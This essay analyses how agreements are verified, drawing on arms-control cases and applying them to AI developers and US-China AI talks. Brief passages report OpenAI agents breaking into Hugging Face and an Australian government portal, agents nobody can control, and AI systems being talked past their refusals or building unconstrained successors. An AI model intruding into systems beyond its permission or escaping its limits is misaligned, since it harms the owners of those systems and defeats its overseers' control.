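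Aviation and nuclear power also had settled standards, so inspectors could check whether a plane matched its approved design or whether an alarm sounded. Nobody can yet write an equally clear test for whether a model is safe, so a limit that lasted until a regulator was satisfied could end too early or never. It would be easier to tie the limit to narrower conditions, such as a year in which outside testers failed to break out of the developer's training environment and auditors found no unreported incidents.

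AI developers would have part of the same motive to create their own version of INPO, since one company's accident can bring investigators to all the others, as the Hugging Face attack did. But US nuclear operators mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO and lost little by sharing what they knew, while AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. The Frontier Model Forum, which four developers founded in 2023 to share safety practices, was much more like Responsible Care when it began. To resemble INPO, it would need inspectors with access to every member, grades that rival chief executives could see, insurance that cost more after a bad grade, and a regulator able to stop a member that ignored the Forum's criticism.

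OpenAI's assessors and the auditors under the White House Accord still work for companies that chose them, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment. This could change before standards are settled or a new industry body exists. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a government office could assign the assessors and have other experts repeat some of their tests.

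## States with a record of breaking agreements

The Federal Aviation Administration could limit Boeing's production until the company satisfied the agency's inspectors, but no authority has similar power over a state. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto measures against themselves. A state that breaks an arms agreement therefore faces consequences only if other states act. They can impose sanctions, build up their own forces or go to war, all of which are expensive for them too.

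The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and that it keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. A state that expects this has little reason to fear being caught cheating. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

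Leaders and their intentions change, and a new government can abandon its predecessor's promise without a court's approval. But the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). In South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and the Soviet Union, new leaders gave up or admitted programs that earlier governments had hidden. Scholars dispute how much a state's record matters in a crisis, but it clearly mattered to inspectors, who had to decide how much of a government's account to accept.

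### South Africa's uranium records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs by 1989. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that year, ended the program and had the bombs taken apart. In 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, a list of its nuclear material but didn't say that some of this material had come from bombs. De Klerk didn't reveal this until March 1993.

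South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not broken the treaty. But it had hidden the bombs for years, so inspectors had reason to suspect that its list of nuclear material was incomplete. The government let them visit any site they asked for and gave them years of operating records from the plant that had enriched uranium for the bombs.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, which makes up 0.711 percent of natural uranium. All the uranium-235 that enters a plant must leave in either the product or the waste. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of the isotope, and produces 99.6 tonnes of waste. If the waste is 0.40 percent uranium-235, it holds 398 kilograms, so the product should hold the other 313. If the waste is really 0.35 percent, the product should hold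 362. A small error in measuring the waste can therefore hide almost 50 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount used in one of South Africa's bombs.

The inspectors found apparent discrepancies in the uranium balance. After further work, they judged that the plant's likely output was consistent with the declaration, and in 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that the list was incomplete. The IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

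The South African government had shredded many of the documents about the weapons, so the plant's operating records were especially valuable. Engineers had written them daily to run the plant, long before anyone planned to show them to inspectors, and it would have been difficult to fake years of consistent records. South Africa also had less reason to cheat by then, since the Cold War was over and Cuban troops had left Angola.

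### Iraq's cheater's dilemma

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under inspection before the Council would lift sanctions. Iraq at first declared only part of what it had. It then secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Because no inspectors had watched, Iraq later struggled to prove what it had destroyed.

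Iraq's leaders then had to decide how much to admit. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that both new revelations and continued denial made the sanctions unlikely to end. Each true admission showed that an earlier declaration had been false and gave inspectors a reason to suspect that more was missing. Iraqi officials therefore tended to admit only what they thought the other side already knew, which made Iraq look like a state that was still hiding weapons.

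In August 1995 Saddam Hussein ordered officials to cooperate fully with inspectors, but they still acted as if they had something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer points to principal-agent problems: a leader can't be sure subordinates will do what he wants. An official who had lied to inspectors for years might have feared punishment for telling the truth, or suspected that the order was a test of loyalty. In a talk at the University of Oxford, she also described disagreements inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose and what to deny.

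*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues instead that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. This fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security forces.

Obstruction is strong evidence of hidden weapons only if a disarmed state would be unlikely to obstruct. Suppose observers think there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq is armed, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time. If a disarmed Iraq would do so only 10 percent of the time, obstruction raises the chance that Iraq is armed to 90 percent. If fear of a coup would make a disarmed Iraq obstruct 70 percent of the time, the chance rises to only 56 percent.

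Both explanations may be right, but they suggest different remedies. If Iraq mainly feared a coup, inspectors who kept military information from Washington might have gained more access. If officials were afraid to confess, Iraq needed an amnesty like the one Siemens offered its employees. In 2003 the United States led an invasion to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### Why thorough inspections can be dangerous

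Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival monitor it. With good enough monitoring, the rival would catch any cheating at once and respond, so it wouldn't need to trust the state's intentions. This is encouraging for a state with a bad record, but inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

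A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be thorough enough to make cheating unprofitable, but it must not reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that arms secretly can either succeed or fail in each period, and its rival may detect a failed attempt. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the state complies when

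(a + (1 − a) × d) × S ≥ a × W − k

Here *a* is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds, *d* is the chance that the rival detects a failed one, and *k* is what the attempt costs. *W* is how much better off the state would be armed than punished, and *S* is the reward for compliance that it would forfeit.

Suppose a is 0.1, W is 110, k is 1 and S is 20. The state complies only if d, the share of failed attempts that are detected, is at least 44 percent. If its rival's spies and satellites would detect 30 percent, inspections have to add at least 14 percentage points. Now suppose the rival would break the deal if it learned secrets worth more than 5. If inspectors learn secrets worth 1 for every ten points of detection they add, they learn secrets worth about 1.4 in total, and the deal works. If they learn secrets worth 5 for every ten points, the total is about 7, and no amount of inspection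 can satisfy both sides.

The theory also explains several events between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors might have discovered its weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the building of large warships, which spies could monitor. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

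Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Their evidence comes partly from the reasons governments gave for refusing inspections. Those reasons may not have been the real ones, since a government that never wanted a deal could also claim to be protecting its secrets.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had secret nuclear programs in the 1980s, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites. In 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and the IAEA carries out its own checks.

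Because ABACC's inspections are reciprocal, each country has to accept the kind of inspection it demands from the other. The inspectors are specialists from a rival program, so they know where someone might hide material. But the two countries weren't planning to attack each other, which made inspections much less dangerous than they seemed to Iraq. ABACC probably owes some of its success to trust that already existed.

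Brazil later showed how a state can protect a secret without ending inspections. In 2004 it refused to let the IAEA see all of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it needed to protect its technology. The two sides agreed to hide the machines but let inspectors check the pipes and the uranium going in and out. The inspectors needed to know whether any uranium was missing, and they could check this without learning how the centrifuges worked.

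### A Soviet radar and Soviet laboratories

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each superpower's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a missile defense. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it.

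The Soviet admission came only after six years, but it was easy to believe because satellites could watch the radar being demolished. It didn't matter much whether Gorbachev was sincere, since a successor who wanted the radar back would have needed years to rebuild it in full view.

The Soviet biological weapons program was far harder to check. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union built a large secret program after joining it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites.

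They made some visits to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories. It also demanded access to Western sites, including those of pharmaceutical companies, which worried about their trade secrets. The process collapsed. The United States still alleges that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program, and Russia denies it.

These inspections were harder than watching a radar, partly because biological research has many legitimate uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses complicates arms control. A tank that can grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so inspectors have to look closely at what a laboratory does, and they may then see its commercial secrets or its defenses against disease. Russia may have refused inspections to protect legitimate secrets, to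 hide a continuing program, or both.

### What Libya taught others

Libya had also cheated, secretly buying equipment for enriching uranium while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 2003, after months of private talks with the United States and Britain, its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American and British teams helped remove the nuclear equipment, and the two governments restored normal relations with Libya.

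In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that Libya's disarmament deal with the United States and Britain had been a way to disarm the country before invading it. The United States and Britain could reply that they intervened to protect civilians, and that the deal had never guaranteed Gaddafi's rule. Even so, other governments could reasonably conclude that a stronger rival might welcome their disarmament and attack them later anyway.

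Gaddafi's death after he gave up his nuclear program gave other leaders a vivid reason to refuse similar offers. It can't explain North Korea's nuclear program, because North Korea had already tested bombs in 2006 and 2009. Gaddafi might not have survived even if he had kept his program, since it was years away from producing a weapon.

After Gaddafi's fall, Libya's new authorities disclosed several hundred chemical munitions that he had never declared. Inspectors had found plenty of evidence that he was disarming, such as crates of equipment leaving the country, but had missed the hidden shells.

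In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes the stronger side's "assurance dilemma". A threat works only if the target believes complying will spare it. If the target expects punishment whatever it does, making the threat more frightening won't help. A state that wants a cheater to disarm therefore has to make its own promise to spare the cheater credible too.

### Promising restraint before gaining power

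That promise is hardest to believe when one state is about to become far more powerful. In their study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest imagine that AI gives the country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way against every other state indefinitely. They stress that this may be impossible. But a rival that feared such an advantage might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would have its own reason to reassure others.

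Patell and Guest call one obstacle the power-shift problem. A penalty that deters a government today may be trivial once AI has made that government much richer and stronger. Suppose a government would gain 50 by attacking a rival today and lose 80 in trade and alliances. If AI raised the gain to 500 and made the country less dependent on others, so that it lost only 20, the penalty would no longer deter it from breaking a promise not to attack. An aggressive government might agree to the penalty now to avoid a war, then break its word once it had the advantage. Years of restraint before the shift would give rivals little evidence of how it would behave afterward.

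The type-shift problem is that intentions may change as well. A president who sincerely promises restraint can leave office, or can come to like the idea of dominance once it is within reach. Patell and Guest give a condition for when a rival would still hold back. If preventive war would cost it c, being dominated would cost it V, and there is a chance p that a restrained government turns aggressive, it refrains from war only if

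p ≤ c / V

If c is 20 and V is 100, the rival will tolerate at most a 20 percent chance that the other government changes its mind. Regular diplomacy could help by giving the rival up-to-date evidence of that government's aims.

The United States could also try to make domination impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. It might build AI systems that can't design certain weapons, or weapons that can't be used to strike first. The simplest constraints are the easiest to make reliable. A missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace only has to detect its location, while one that fires only in self-defense has to determine who attacked first, and either side might try to deceive it.

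These guarantees face serious obstacles. Users can often get AI systems to do things they are supposed to refuse, and a system that designs only useful civilian technology may still produce something with military value. Such a system might also help build a successor without the same limits. Rivals would have to confirm that the systems they know about are limited and that the United States has no others. Inspectors in South Africa faced the second task with enriched uranium, which is much harder to make than software is to copy.

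Deposits bind a state less completely but might work sooner. The United States could place AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This avoids a problem with cash deposits, which a government might recover before breaking its word. But a government with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

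Penalties could also be automatic, as in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto couldn't protect a violator. European governments used this mechanism in 2025 and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China rejected the decision. Even an automatic penalty therefore relied on other states to enforce it.

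Patell and Guest find that restraint is very hard to make credible to a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. None of their less speculative measures would be likely to reassure such a rival completely. But real governments are uncertain about much of this. In the earlier example, suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 50 percent chance that, if it is, the United States would get it. The risk of domination is then only a quarter of p, so the rival can tolerate a p as high as 80 percent instead of 20 percent. If the rival expects to catch up within a few years, the promise needs to last only until then.

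Uncertainty could also make a rival more alarmed than it should be. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American state power. A Chinese official might therefore treat a company's breakthrough as a state weapon even if the US government had no access to it.

### What the United States and China doubt

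The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these risks. According to Fudan University, they agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI and held one round in Geneva in May 2024. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, revived the idea at a summit in May 2026. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, although Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

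The US and Chinese governments each have reasons to doubt the other. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. More recently, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

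Chinese officials can point out that the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, when Trump replaced Obama's policy with his own. They can also question Washington's motives for talking. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the United States was afraid of losing the AI race and would keep tightening its controls. Three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips in other countries. China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule broke no promise made in the dialogue, but it probably strengthened suspicions that Washington wants to use safety talks to protect its lead.

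China may also doubt that the American government can control its own companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, though no one in the American government intended it. If similar agents entered a Chinese hospital's network, the Chinese government might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

### What they have agreed since September

On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). He had earlier suggested they could discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep terrorists and other groups from acquiring cyber and biological weapons (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

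After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account made a general promise of more cooperation on AI.

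Even Bessent's descriptions of the agreement differ. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", but also of a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish might violate the first version but not the second. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

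The agreement also depends heavily on the two leaders. Trump reassured Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term has only about two years left. A written agreement between their governments would give officials on both sides something to defend after he leaves.

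### What each side could check

The undertakings discussed since September differ in how much evidence the other government could gather.

| Undertaking | What the other side could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about serious incidents | Whether warnings match the intrusions it detects itself | A shared threshold and national reporting rules |
| Exchange testing methods | Whether the methods work on released models | Access to unreleased models |
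| Keep humans in military decisions | Very little from outside | A written definition and access to military records |

The third undertaking is the hardest to check because an autonomous weapon and one with a human operator can look the same from a distance. A human may also approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds without understanding it. Inspectors would need records of how commanders make decisions, which are among the secrets a military most wants to keep from its rival.

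The incident channel is more promising. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. Congress hasn't yet passed the FRONTIER Act, so the United States lacks a general federal reporting law. Washington could therefore fail to warn Beijing simply because a company hadn't reported an incident.

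Each government could check some of the warnings against its own evidence. Suppose China finds ten serious intrusions by American AI agents, and the United States had already warned it about seven. If those ten are typical, the United States is reporting about 70 percent of such incidents. But complaining about the other three would show the United States which intrusions China can detect, so China might prefer to stay silent. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

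A limit on training would require far more access, and the two governments have not announced one. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their study of hardware checks as an answer to how the United States and China could verify such a deal. Tracking chips is easier when few companies and countries have them. American export controls have helped concentrate the supply, but they also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it developed its own, so inspectors would increasingly need access to Chinese factories.

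Inspectors in a data center could also learn where to aim a cyberattack or how to steal a model. One building may serve banks, researchers and the military, so a government can't easily open one part and hide the rest. An arrangement like the one at Resende might let inspectors count the chips and measure the power supply without seeing any code. They would detect a site with too many chips, but couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

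Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If so, the incident channel is the best place for each government to start building a record. A warning from Washington to Beijing about an intrusion that China's defenders had missed would be good evidence of candor, because Washington could probably have kept quiet without getting caught.
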